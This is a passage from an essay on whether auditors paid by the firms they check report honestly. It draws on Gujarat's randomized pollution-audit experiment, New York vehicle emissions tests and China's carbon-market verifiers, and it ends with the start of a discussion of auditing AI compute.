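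The auditors in Gujarat measured local pollutants, not greenhouse gases. They measured particles, sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from boiler chimneys, and organic waste, ammonia and solids in wastewater. These pollutants suit a test of auditors' honesty because an engineer can return to the same chimney a week later and repeat the measurement.

### Audits that cost less than the work

Gujarat's audit system began with a lawsuit by farmers, who complained in 1995 that factories were dumping waste into an irrigation canal. The Gujarat High Court responded by requiring audits of polluting factories, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples and sent a yearly report to the plant and the regulator.

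The system had several safeguards on paper. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, which is stricter than the EU's rule that only the lead auditor must take a break. Each four-person team needed particular science and engineering degrees, had to renew its certificate every two years, and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. If the regulator found a report inaccurate, it could decertify the auditor and void the auditor's reports for other plants.

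Hardly anyone trusted the reports, and the regulator considered them too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them. They lost in 2010, when the court ordered the regulator to make sure the data did not "collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

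Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees. But a proper audit of a textile factory, by far the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about 40,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the required samples. If the plant and the auditor had agreed on the result in advance, they had no reason to pay for measurements.

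### Four changes at 233 plants

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them to follow new rules in 2009 and 2010. The other 240, the control plants, kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the new rules, the researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool raised for the study. The fee covered the average cost of a proper audit and left a small profit.

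Engineers from independent colleges also repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These backchecks measured the same pollutants at the same chimney or outlet. Auditors knew what share of readings would be repeated, but the engineers came unannounced. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants themselves, so they couldn't win clients by finding fault with a rival.

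In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter earned 40,000, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000, but auditors in the top group earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than those in the bottom group, a difference of almost three quarters of what control plants paid for an audit.

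To score an auditor, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading from the audit reading for each pollutant. They divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings, a measure of how widely they varied, to put all the pollutants on a common scale. Suppose an auditor reports 28 milligrams per litre of biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, when the limit is 30, and the backcheck finds 130. The standard deviation for plants that discharged without further treatment was 203, so the score for this pollutant is (28 − 130) ÷ 203, or about −0.5.

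The researchers averaged the scores for six water measures, including acidity, and separately averaged those for three air pollutants. The overall score was the average of the two results, with zero meaning a perfect match. An auditor that averages −0.4 on water and −0.2 on air scores −0.3 overall, which means that it reports too little pollution.

Auditors could game the formula by understating a pollutant that was over the limit and overstating one that was safely below it, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The pay groups also depended on how auditors ranked against each other, so if all had lied equally, half would still have earned the top rate. But an auditor would have had to trust its competitors to keep lying when each could earn more by telling the truth.

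Near the end of the second year, the engineers also backchecked a sample of control plants, without warning the auditors or telling the regulator what they found. These readings made it possible to tell which group of auditors reported more accurately. The earlier experiment, in which accountants judged a company more favorably when they imagined working for it, had no such benchmark.

### Readings just below the limit

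Auditors at control plants reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but backchecks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously clustered just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings at control plants were within the limit in the backchecks. In the auditors' reports, the share was 29 percentage points higher, at about 85%. The auditors therefore reported about 15% of readings as over the limit, compared with about 44% in the backchecks, which means they left out about two thirds of the violations.

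The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, but the backchecks did not. The backchecks would have clustered there too if plants had cleaned up just enough to comply, or if officials had set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. Advance notice of the auditor's visit is also unlikely to explain the difference. Plants could have switched on their filters for the day, but plants under the new rules had the same notice, and their auditors' reports came much closer to the backchecks.

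The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors apparently found it cheaper to write down a number just below the limit than to measure the smoke and document a very low reading. A clean plant gained nothing from this, so the wish to please clients doesn't fully explain the false reports. They don't look like honest mistakes either, because an incompetent auditor's errors would fall on both sides of the limit.

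The new rules removed most of the false reports. The table shows how much higher the share of readings within the limit was in the auditors' reports than in the backchecks.

| Pollutants | Plants that hired their own auditor | Plants with an assigned auditor |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 points | 5 points |
| Water | 27 points | 11 points |
| Air | 31 points | −3 points |

The study's best-known result is the drop from 29 points to 5, a cut of about 80% in false reports of compliance. For air pollution, the gap disappeared, and auditors were slightly stricter than the backchecks. Auditors still made wastewater look cleaner than it was, but much less often than before.

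About 30% of the plants filed no audit report in a typical year, and the new rules did not change that. The comparison could still be misleading if the plants that filed under the new rules differed from those that filed under the old ones. When Duflo and colleagues adjusted for those plants' characteristics, the estimated drop in false reports shrank from 23 percentage points to 19, still a large effect.

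### The same auditors under both systems

The researchers invited all certified private auditors to take part and got more volunteers than they needed. The volunteers may have been better or more honest than the rest, in which case the new rules would have attracted good auditors without changing how anyone behaved.

Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second checked both plants that the researchers had assigned to them and plants that had hired them in the usual way. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at the assigned plants. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the kind of firm that volunteered can't explain it.

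The comparison also rules out some other explanations. If the higher fees had helped firms buy better equipment, or if taking part in a study had made them more careful in general, their reports for control plants should have improved too.

The experiment also helps show whether verifiers fail through bias or incompetence, which the CDM suspensions left open. In Gujarat, the same firms reported more pollution at plants that had not chosen them, so a lack of skill can hardly be the main reason for their low readings at plants that had. A firm might have sent its best team to the assigned plants, but that would still have been a response to the new rules.

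The evidence is weaker when it is limited to readings that the engineers repeated. The same firms were again more accurate at assigned plants, but there were so few of these readings that the difference could have been due to chance. The 18-point result uses far more data but does not correct for how much each plant actually polluted. The lack of correction probably makes the effect look smaller than it was, because the assigned plants became cleaner during the experiment.

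### Why one change might not be enough

Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one of the four changes would bring most of the benefit on its own, because each leaves a loophole that another closes.

The higher fee made honest work affordable, but without backchecks it would have given auditors little reason to do it. Honest work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than making up the numbers, while the new fee was 21,000 rupees higher than the old one. An auditor who had been inventing readings would have earned about 5,000 rupees less per plant by becoming honest, and could have kept the whole increase by continuing to invent them.

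A central pool needs random assignment, because plants would otherwise keep choosing lenient auditors. A plant could still bribe its assigned auditor, though, and if the fee stayed at 24,000 rupees, even an auditor who refused the bribe could not afford to take all the samples.

Backchecks make bribery riskier. If the engineers repeat one visit in five, an auditor who falsifies all three visits to one plant has a 49% chance of facing a backcheck there, and one who does so at ten plants has a 99.9% chance of facing at least one. But if plants choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in work, so an auditor may accept some risk of exposure, especially if the regulator rarely decertifies anyone.

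The experiment did not test this reasoning, though it is plausible. All 233 plants got the whole package, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from each part. To test every combination of the four changes, the researchers would have needed 16 groups of about 30 plants each, too small for clear results.

Auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy only from the second year, when the pollution they reported at assigned plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation after falling during the first year. Duflo and colleagues explain the fall by suggesting that the plants were getting cleaner, though some auditors may also have become less careful once they saw that a poor score had no consequences. In either case, the sudden rise suggests that the bonus itself mattered.

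Backchecks alone may also have improved audit reports. When engineers began checking control plants, audit firms that had recently had a backcheck started to report more accurately at other control plants, where the owners still chose and paid them. The researchers call this evidence tentative. It suggests that the fear of a second measurement can improve reports even when the client pays the auditor, which lends some support to defenders of the client-pays model.

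The experiment therefore shows that a different payer and stricter checks worked very well together, but it does not settle the argument over which is the better reform. Critics of client payment often cite it, but it does not show that a regulator could get an 80% improvement just by paying the auditors itself.

### Cleaner plants

About six months after the last audits, engineers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the researchers' own network, describes this as a 28% reduction.

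The dirtiest plants accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and most of it was in wastewater. Some of these plants polluted less but still exceeded the legal limit. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

The regulator's penalties explain this pattern fairly well. Its own inspectors rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for exceeding a limit by less than half. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator made one of these threats over 70% of the time. The worst polluters were therefore the main ones with reason to fear an accurate report.

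The size of the effect is uncertain because a few control plants had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, since those plants had a history of violations and high readings for other pollutants.

More accurate reports could affect a wider range of plants in the EU's carbon market than in Gujarat, because a plant must surrender an allowance for every additional tonne reported, whether or not an official decides to punish the plant.

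### How far the result carries

The experiment lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors and backcheckers who met year after year might eventually have started to collude. But auditors who knew that the scheme would end had less reason to protect their place in it, so a permanent version might have made them more careful.

Outside funders paid for the central pool, so nobody had to persuade the plants to do so. A permanent scheme would need a levy or a compulsory fee. The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mainly from cleaner air and water. They call these figures tentative, partly because they counted only the purchase of pollution-control equipment and not the cost of running it.

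Gujarat's old system was also unusually easy to improve. In the blog post *Illustrating the obvious*, gulzar05 (2015) objects that nobody needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors are more honest than ones the factory picks. That seems too dismissive, given that most of the world still lets the factory pick, but the low starting point does matter. A verifier in the EU already faces yearly accreditation checks, so it would struggle to invent all its readings for long. Changing who pays would probably achieve less in the EU, where there should be fewer false reports to prevent. Evidence from other markets, such as vehicle testing, can help show whether Gujarat was a special case.

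Fabricating readings also differs from the unconscious bias that Bazerman and his colleagues describe, because someone who writes down a number without taking a sample knows what he is doing. Pay and backchecks can deter this. They may do less about a verifier who honestly believes a client's doubtful forecast, although a verifier with no client to please should be less tempted to believe it.

Backchecks would work differently in a carbon market because a cement plant reports its total emissions for the year, which an engineer cannot measure by visiting the chimney afterwards. A second verifier would have to retest the weighbridge, take new coal samples and trace the invoices. This is possible but slower, and the plant may have burned the coal by then.

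Lenient verification would also be harder to spot in data from plants that must buy an allowance for every tonne they emit. Factories in Gujarat had to meet a pollution limit, so false readings clustered just below it. A plant that buys allowances saves money with any understatement, so false reports would not cluster around a particular number.

An engineer could recheck the wind farm's electricity meter, but no backcheck could test the claim that the project needed the credits. The regulator therefore could not base a verifier's pay on the accuracy of that claim.

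### What Gujarat kept and what it dropped

In 2012, the regulator's leaders approved a reform based on the experiment, but they also needed the court's permission, which took three years. The new scheme took effect on 1 April 2015, according to Atmiya University's *Manual for Environmental Audit and Consultancy Cell*. Software now picks each plant's auditor at random, so neither the plant nor an official has any say. J-PAL explains that plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

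The plan also included backchecks by academic experts, which required sending engineers to factories. These had still not begun in 2019, when officials were only reading through the audit reports. The regulator had kept the parts of the plan that software could handle. A former official told 3ie that it had adopted the suggestions that were "practicable" and left the rest for later. 3ie does not list accuracy pay among the changes.

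If Duflo and colleagues are right that the changes depend on one another, this version should work less well than the one they tested. A plant can't choose its auditor, but the two can still collude with little risk that anyone will remeasure the emissions.

India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later reviewed the scheme's audit reports from 26 industrial sites, including power stations and refineries, for 2017–18 and 2018–19. *Other important issues*, a chapter of CAG's 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat, says that the scheme's auditors recorded air readings that did not match those from the regulator's inspections or from continuous monitors. CAG does not say whether the auditors' readings were too low, and pollution varies from day to day, so the mismatch doesn't prove that they were lying. Backchecks within a couple of weeks would have helped settle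 the question.

CAG also complained that most of the reports did not calculate a plant's total emissions and that the public could not read any of them. It concluded that these gaps defeated the purpose of the scheme. The regulator was also badly short of staff. In 2018 the state government had abolished 223 of the regulator's 728 posts, although the number of permits the regulator had issued under the main pollution laws had more than tripled in 12 years.

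Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar plans, but according to 3ie, neither changed its system. Unlike Gujarat, they had no court order requiring audits and no established group of auditors. Odisha State Pollution Control Board's *Third party inspection of medium risk industries (Orange category)* (2017) proposed that the board choose auditors at random and pay them from fixed yearly fees of 15,000 or 25,000 rupees per plant. Plants that submitted an audit would also have been exempt from routine inspections, so the board would have lost one of its main ways of checking the auditors.

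Some of the same researchers later tested a method in Surat that depends less on auditors. Factories installed devices that continuously send particle readings from their chimneys, and the researchers randomly selected half of 344 factories to join a market in pollution permits. Those factories cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest, according to J-PAL.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) adopted random assignment of auditors nationwide in its Environment Audit Rules. The rules bar auditors from checking their own work or having a financial interest in the project, and the government can suspend or ban those who falsify data. The agency in charge must monitor auditors' performance, but its listed duties do not include backchecks. The rules leave fee levels and the payment method to later guidelines, so the government could still set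 fees too low to cover a proper audit.

The rules are also unclear about who chooses the auditor. One rule requires random assignment, but another lists audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" (the firm behind the project) among an auditor's tasks. These audits do no harm if a firm uses them privately to find its own mistakes. But if the regulator accepts them as proof of compliance, firms will be able to choose their auditors again.

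## Evidence from vehicle tests and China's carbon markets

Drivers in New York State choose who tests their cars' emissions, much as Gujarat's factories once chose their auditors. The state licenses private garages, petrol stations and car dealers to do the tests, and fixes the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Since stations can't compete on price, one way they can attract customers is by passing their cars.

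*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition makes stations more lenient, using 28 million vehicle tests from 2007 to 2010. The tests came from 11,423 stations, some in crowded parts of the city and others with no competitor for miles.

### Why a garage would pass a bad car

The inspector plugs into the car's computer, which monitors the engine and the emissions controls. When the computer detects a fault, it turns on a warning light and stores a code, and the car fails the inspection. A mechanic can erase the code and turn off the light without repairing anything, for instance by disconnecting the battery.

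Wiping the code also resets several "readiness indicators", which show whether the car has been driven enough for its computer to check for faults. A car built between 1996 and 2000 could still pass with two of these indicators unset, but a newer car was allowed only one. Wiping the code was therefore more likely to get an older car through the test. In a University of California experiment, half of the faulty cars that researchers reset could pass under the looser limit, and a quarter could pass under the stricter one.

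Few garages would risk their licence for an $11 fee by passing a car that should fail, but most also do repairs. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return the next year, and maintaining a typical Jeep cost its owner more than $2,000 a year, about half of which was gross profit for the garage. Failing a car could also bring in repair work, but that work was limited because the driver could take the car to another station for a second test, and the state gave a one-year exemption to cars that still failed after $450 of repairs.

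The driver is in much the same position as a cement plant that can change its verifier. Both need a favourable result from a private firm, gain little from greater accuracy, and can go elsewhere next year. The plant probably has more influence because it is a bigger customer and can ask other plants which verifiers are easy to deal with. But a verifier has to leave a long file that an assessor can read, while a garage leaves only a short electronic record.

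### What nearby competitors changed

Bennett and colleagues counted each station's competitors within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, and found an average of 1.6. After adjusting for the car's mileage, age, make and model, as well as the area and the year, they found that each additional competitor raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Since about 7% of cars failed, one more competitor meant that roughly one in 80 failing cars would pass instead.

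Cars in crowded areas might simply be in better condition, so the more convincing evidence comes from comparing different kinds of cars and stations.

| Tests | Change in pass rate for each extra competitor, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cars from 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (could be chance) |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
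| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
| Stations open to the public | +0.09 |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | −0.82 |

Competition among stations raised the pass rate for the cars that were easiest to cheat with but did not raise it for newer cars. It also made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. Better mechanics or cars in better condition would not easily explain this pattern.

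The fleet stations belonged to city governments, universities and utilities, and had no outside customers to lose. Their pass rates fell as the number of competing stations nearby rose. Cars in areas with many stations may therefore have been in worse condition than average, in which case the main estimate understates how lenient the public stations were.

Where there were no competitors, fleet stations also passed 4.3 percentage points fewer cars than public ones. This is surprising, because an organisation that tests its own cars seems to have the worst conflict of interest. Fleet cars may fail more often because they get harder use. Fleet stations may also have less reason to cheat than a business that wants the driver to come back. A police garage, for example, gains no customer by passing a faulty car and still has to maintain it.

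New stations responded most strongly to competition. They couldn't offer introductory prices, and 40% of them closed within a year. The pass rate at a new station with no competitors was almost one percentage point lower than at an established station, and on these estimates new stations became more lenient than established ones only when they had at least five competitors nearby. Bennett and colleagues' claim that newcomers lead a "race to the bottom" therefore seems overstated. Still, the strong effect of competition on new stations is a warning for regulators who want to attract many new verifiers, as the EU does for imported goods.

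The overall effect of nearby competitors was small. If no station had had a competitor within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure over the four years, an increase of about 2%. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York had estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should fail passed fraudulently. Competition within 0.2 miles can explain only a little of that. But drivers who want a lenient test will travel farther than that, so even an isolated garage can lose customers to a more lenient one. The 39,000 figure is the effect of a small difference in competition, and removing drivers' choice of station could have a much larger effect.

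Bennett and colleagues also caution that their results don't firmly establish cause and effect, because stations choose where to open. The leniency persisted despite enforcement by the state, which in 2010 carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

All customers in New York paid a fixed price for the test, so the data can't show what would happen if the state paid. The data suggest that a fixed fee is not enough to prevent conflicts of interest when customers still choose the tester, which supports combining a central pool with random assignment.

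### Beijing stops paying for verification

Beijing's trial carbon market came closer to testing the effect of who pays the verifier. The market opened in 2013, and for three years the city assigned verifiers to firms and paid the verifiers' fees. In 2016 it told firms to hire and pay their own verifiers to check their 2015 emissions, because it wanted to spend the money on checking firms new to the market. Hubei, an industrial province with its own trial market, continued to pay its verifiers.

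Chen and Li, in *Regulating Emissions Data Quality, Cost, and Intergovernmental Relations*, list Beijing among the trial markets where firms could choose their verifiers. The city's 2014 rules allowed this, but in practice firms could not choose until the 2016 change. Shenzhen also let firms choose but, like Tianjin, did not let them keep the same verifier for three years in a row. Fujian made spot checks and let firms appeal to another verifier, which the government appointed.

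Researchers compared the emissions that 403 organisations in Beijing and 63 firms in Hubei had reported with the figures their verifiers approved.

| | 2012 emissions | 2014 emissions | 2015 emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in Beijing | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| Who paid in Beijing | The city | The city | The firms |
| Average gap in Hubei | No data | 6% | 5% |
| Who paid in Hubei | No data | The province | The province |

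Hubei's small improvement could be due to chance. Its sample also covers fewer than half of the 164 firms in the market, because many did not submit their own figures. The missing firms may well have been the worst at counting their emissions.

The gap between reported and verified emissions shrinks when plants report more accurately, but also when verifiers check less carefully. If the cement plant reports 400,000 tonnes but emitted 423,000, a strict verifier corrects the figure, which leaves a gap of 5.4% of the verified total, while a lenient one accepts the plant's figure, which leaves no gap even though the final figure is wrong.

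In Beijing, most of the improvement seems to have come from better reporting. Across 1,612 verification reports, the average number of errors per firm fell from 3.7 to 1.9. Misunderstandings of the rules fell most, followed by careless mistakes. Some firms had confused their units and reported up to 1,000 times their real emissions. The gap had also shrunk to 4% while the city was still paying the verifiers, so client payment cannot explain that drop.

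A better test of bias separates corrections that hurt firms from those that helped them. Firms wanted a high figure for 2012, which determined their free allowances, and low figures in later years. The researchers' estimates imply that corrections against firms' interests shrank by about 10 percentage points between 2012 and 2014. They did not shrink further in 2015, when firms took over paying for verification. If verifiers had begun to favor their new clients, these corrections should have shrunk again that year.

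The researchers also looked for firms that shopped around for lenient verifiers. One of the eight main verifiers was about six percentage points stricter than the largest, so a firm could have gained by choosing a more lenient one. Yet fewer than a third of firms changed verifiers in 2015. Firms that had received unfavourable results were no more likely to switch, and those that switched did not tend to choose a more lenient or lower-rated verifier. But this was the firms' first chance to choose, and many may not yet have known which verifiers were lenient.

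Beijing introduced stronger checks in the same year, which complicates the comparison. Three independent experts scored every verification report, and the city paid a second verifier to visit about a third of the firms. Verifiers with low scores could lose access to the market. The results could therefore mean either that client payment had little effect or that the new checks kept it from making verifiers more lenient.

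Both explanations lend some support to the client-pays model. With strong checks, verifiers working for the firms seem to have done no worse than those that had worked for the city, at least for one year. The researchers thought that such checks might also cost the city far less than paying for every verification. Verifiers on the city's second visits found no evidence of manipulation or collusion. However, most of the original visits had lasted one day, and the second verifiers worked long after the firms had burned their coal, so a well-forged record could have fooled both sets of verifiers.

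From 2017, the city of Beijing made firms choose a new verifier every three years. Officials evidently still worried that verifiers and firms would grow too close.

### The verifiers the environment ministry named

In July 2021 China opened a national carbon market, at first only for power companies. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment's trial rules for the market, *碳排放权交易管理办法（试行）* (2020), put provincial governments in charge of verification and let them hire private firms through public procurement. According to Chen and Li, the ministry's guidelines also bar these firms from advising large emitters or managing their carbon assets. On paper, these rules gave critics of client payment most of what they wanted, since the power company neither chose nor paid its verifier.

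Between October and December 2021 the ministry sent 31 teams to inspect power companies and the firms that served them. In March 2022 it accused four service firms of fraud or negligence. Only two were accused over their work as verifiers, although Dialogue Earth's *Environment ministry slams companies for falsified emissions data* calls all four "auditing companies". The table draws on S&P Global (2022) and Hou's *Monitoring companies slammed for enabling false carbon emission reports* (2022).

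| Firm | Role in the case | What the ministry accused it of |
|---|---|---|
| Zhongtan Nengtou | Consultant | Tampering with coal test reports and advising clients to submit fake samples |
| Liaoning Dongmei | Testing laboratory | Issuing monthly test reports with false dates for coal that clients had sent in batches |
| SinoCarbon | Verifier | Having staff sign for work they had not done, and ignoring faked tests and obvious errors |
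| Qingdao Xinuo | Verifier | Walking around sites taking photographs, and claiming to have checked coal records that did not exist |

The coal tests mattered because power companies calculate their emissions by multiplying the amount of coal they burn by its carbon content. Suppose a plant burns 1 million tonnes of coal that is 55% carbon. If a false test lowers that figure to 52%, the plant will underreport its emissions by about 110,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and checking the coal's weight or the fuel invoices won't reveal the error.

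Zhongtan Nengtou had an obvious financial motive to help its clients. The ministry said the firm's contracts promised to turn power companies' losses on allowances into profits. The power companies had hired the firm to do this, so the case is about dishonest consultants and provides little evidence about verifiers.

SinoCarbon and Qingdao Xinuo are more relevant. Under the national rules, they were probably working for provincial governments, so a wish to keep earning fees from a power company can't easily explain what they did. A verifier hired by a province gains nothing by pleasing the plant, but it can save several days' work by skipping the checks. The province probably won't notice if it rarely repeats the checks itself.

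Economists call this moral hazard, which occurs when someone takes less care because the person who hired them can't see how hard they are working. Xie and Faure (2025), in *The Regulation of Third-Party Verification Entities in Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading Schemes*, give it as one reason why China needs to regulate verifiers. Another is adverse selection, in which a buyer who can't tell good verifiers from bad ones may end up with the bad ones. Both problems can occur whether a plant or a province hires the verifier. The backchecks in Gujarat guarded against moral hazard.

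The province may not want to find many errors either, because local power companies would then have to buy more allowances. In October 2021 the ministry asked local authorities to recheck both the emissions reports and the verification reports for 2019 and 2020, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE calls for improvement of emissions data quality control*. Provinces that had organised the verification were therefore looking for faults in work they had paid for. Sending in its own teams was a sensible way for the ministry to avoid this problem.

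The four cases show that verifiers can fail badly even when they don't depend on the emitter for their fee. They can't show how common bad verification was, because the inspectors concentrated on the main service firms and their clients. There was also no comparable group of verifiers working for power companies.

On the day of the announcement, SinoCarbon admitted errors and listed steps to correct them, but said that Covid quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that power companies had deceived it with forged documents. Neither problem explains why people signed for verifications they had not carried out, although travel was difficult at the time and a good forgery can fool a careful verifier.

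### Small fines, then larger ones

In 2022, a power company that filed a false report faced a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. At an assumed price of 50 yuan a tonne, the 110,000 missing tonnes would be worth 5.5 million yuan, more than 180 times the maximum fine. If the company also failed to correct its report in time, the province could deduct the missing tonnes from the company's allowances for the next year. Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation* reports that Anhui province fined one company 20,000 yuan.

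The trial rules made verifiers responsible for the accuracy of their findings but set no fine for them. The ministry referred the four firms to local authorities for further investigation, and Hou noted that the ministry had not disclosed any punishments. Chen and Li argue that public naming and the threat of losing contracts were together a powerful deterrent that prompted the firms to improve. They cite SinoCarbon's own statement as an example, which is weak evidence because any firm in its position would promise to do better.

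China's State Council later raised the penalties sharply in its interim regulations on carbon trading, *碳排放权交易管理暂行条例* (2024), which took effect in May 2024.

| Who broke the rules | Penalty |
|---|---|
| A company that falsifies its emissions report | Five to ten times its illegal gains, or 500,000 to 2 million yuan if it gained less than 500,000 |
| A verifier or consultant that falsifies a review or report | Five to ten times its illegal gains, or 200,000 to 1 million yuan if it gained less than 200,000; a ban in serious cases |
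| A laboratory that issues false tests | Five to ten times its illegal gains, or 20,000 to 100,000 yuan if it gained less than 20,000; loss of its licence in serious cases |
| The responsible staff at any of these service firms | 20,000 to 200,000 yuan and a five-year ban, or a lifetime ban in serious cases |

The bans on individuals are a useful addition, because in the incentive model only the verification company lost money when the regulator caught it. An auditor who could lose her career has a reason to refuse when a manager tells her to sign for a site she has never visited. But a laboratory's minimum fine is still very small compared with what a false coal test can be worth to its client.

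The regulations also bar a firm from both writing and reviewing emissions reports within the same province. This is broader than the EU's ban, which applies to the plant that a firm has advised. However, a firm could still write reports for a power group's plants in one province and review reports from the group's plants in another. A verifier that hopes to win the group's consulting work would have a reason to be lenient, even though a provincial government pays for the review.

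Provinces still organise verification and can pay private firms to help. Officials may inspect these firms on site, but the regulations do not require officials to repeat a fixed share of the checks. Some cities have tried to supervise their verifiers more closely. The Shanghai Ecology and Environment Bureau's *上海市碳排放核查第三方机构管理办法* (2024) provides for the bureau to supervise the verifiers it commissions for the city's own carbon market. The Chongqing Ecology and Environment Bureau's *重庆市碳排放核查机构管理细则* (2025) goes further, with an open selection process and regular evaluations. Whether such evaluations make verifiers more accurate will depend on what the bureaus measure, since a firm can write a well-presented report without inspecting the site thoroughly.

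### Which evidence isolates payment

The table ranks the evidence by how well it separates the effect of client payment from everything else, with the best first.

| Evidence | Did the payer change? | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's pollution audits | Yes, at random | Plants also lost their choice of auditor, and fees and backchecks changed too |
| The experiment with accountants | Only the imagined client changed, at random | No real fee and no known right answer |
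| Beijing's trial market | Yes, for all firms at once | Stronger checks began in the same year, and nobody measured the true emissions |
| New York's vehicle tests | No | The data isolate competition fairly well, but not payment |
| China's national market | No; provinces were in charge throughout | Inspectors picked the firms, and there was no client-paid group |
| The CDM suspensions and Verra's discredited projects | No; developers always paid | Inexperience, haste and bad rules |

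The Gujarat study seems the better one to put first, because it had real fees and independent measurements. The experiment with accountants could arguably come first instead, because the researchers varied only the imagined client, which makes it clearer what caused the effect.

The New York evidence ranks low in the table only because the table is about payment. It is the best evidence that competition for customers matters in itself, even when the price is fixed. China's national market also supports a narrower point, that verification can be worthless even when a public body pays for it.

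Beijing could have run a much better test at little extra cost. If the city had introduced its expert reviews and second visits a year before it stopped paying for verification, the same checks would have applied before and after the change in payment. It could also have moved only a random half of the firms to the new arrangement and kept paying for the rest.

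## Whether paid auditors of AI compute would face the same incentives

Verifiers in China often had to check coal that power plants had already burned. Auditing AI computing power, or "compute", would be easier in one respect, because AI chips stay in their data centers and someone else can recount them. Researchers have begun to work out how countries could use such checks to enforce limits on AI. If AI firms chose and paid their auditors, as EU cement plants do with their emissions verifiers, the auditors would have most of the same reasons to be lenient as those verifiers, and a few new ones.

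### What the auditor would check

Suppose a country joins an agreement that limits how much compute its firms may use to train AI models. One firm has a hall with 1,000 racks, each holding 72 AI chips. It files a compute declaration, and the government adds up all the firms' declarations and reports the total to the other members.

The declaration would state how many chips the firm has, where they are, how much computing they can do and which large jobs they have run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says countries could verify the amount, use and location of compute now or in the near future.

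| What the firm declares | How an auditor could check it | How the firm could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Count the racks, open some and compare serial numbers with purchase records | Leave some racks off the list |
| Location | Visit the site | Move chips between visits, or rent capacity abroad |
| Capacity | Multiply the number of chips by their speed, and compare the result with the hall's power supply | Describe fast chips as slower ones |
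| Large computing runs | Read the logs and repeat part of the work | Leave out part of a run, or split it in two |

The number and location of chips are physical facts, so two honest auditors should get nearly the same answer. They could not expect to agree as closely on the wind farm's claim that it needed carbon credits. The most advanced AI also needs large data centers, which the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers easier to monitor than data or algorithms. One company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. An auditor could therefore compare a firm's declaration with sales records from outside the firm, much as a verifier compares a plant's coal use with invoices.

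Counting the operations in a training run, the long computation that produces a model, takes more judgement. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) point out in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that developers often train several versions of a model and discard most of them. Developers may also train a large "teacher" model and use its output to train a smaller one. Casper and colleagues argue that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a misleadingly low cost of under $6 million for one model because it left out the cost of the teacher.

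Suppose a rule applies to models that take more than 10 × 10²⁵ operations to train. A firm spends 8 × 10²⁵ on the final version, 2 × 10²⁵ on the teacher model and 1.5 × 10²⁵ on discarded versions. The total of 11.5 × 10²⁵ is over the limit, but the firm can stay below it by counting only the final version. Casper and colleagues want firms to count everything and file an itemized report that an auditor can check. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI companies, recommended leaving discarded versions out of the count.

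An auditor working for the firm could accept the narrower count in good faith, just as a CDM verifier could accept a doubtful electricity forecast. But the discarded versions really existed and probably left logs, so a clear rule would settle most of these disputes. Some would remain, for example over the work that Casper and colleagues would let firms exclude because it was done only to reduce risks to society. A firm could stretch that description to cover work that also made its model more capable.

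*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats checking declared compute and making sure nobody has undeclared compute as separate tasks. A firm may well hire an auditor to check its declaration, but it will not hire one to search the country for data centers that it left out.

### Current audits are about safety

No law or registry appears to require firms to pay for an audit of their compute yet. US states have begun to require or regulate AI audits, but those audits are about safety.

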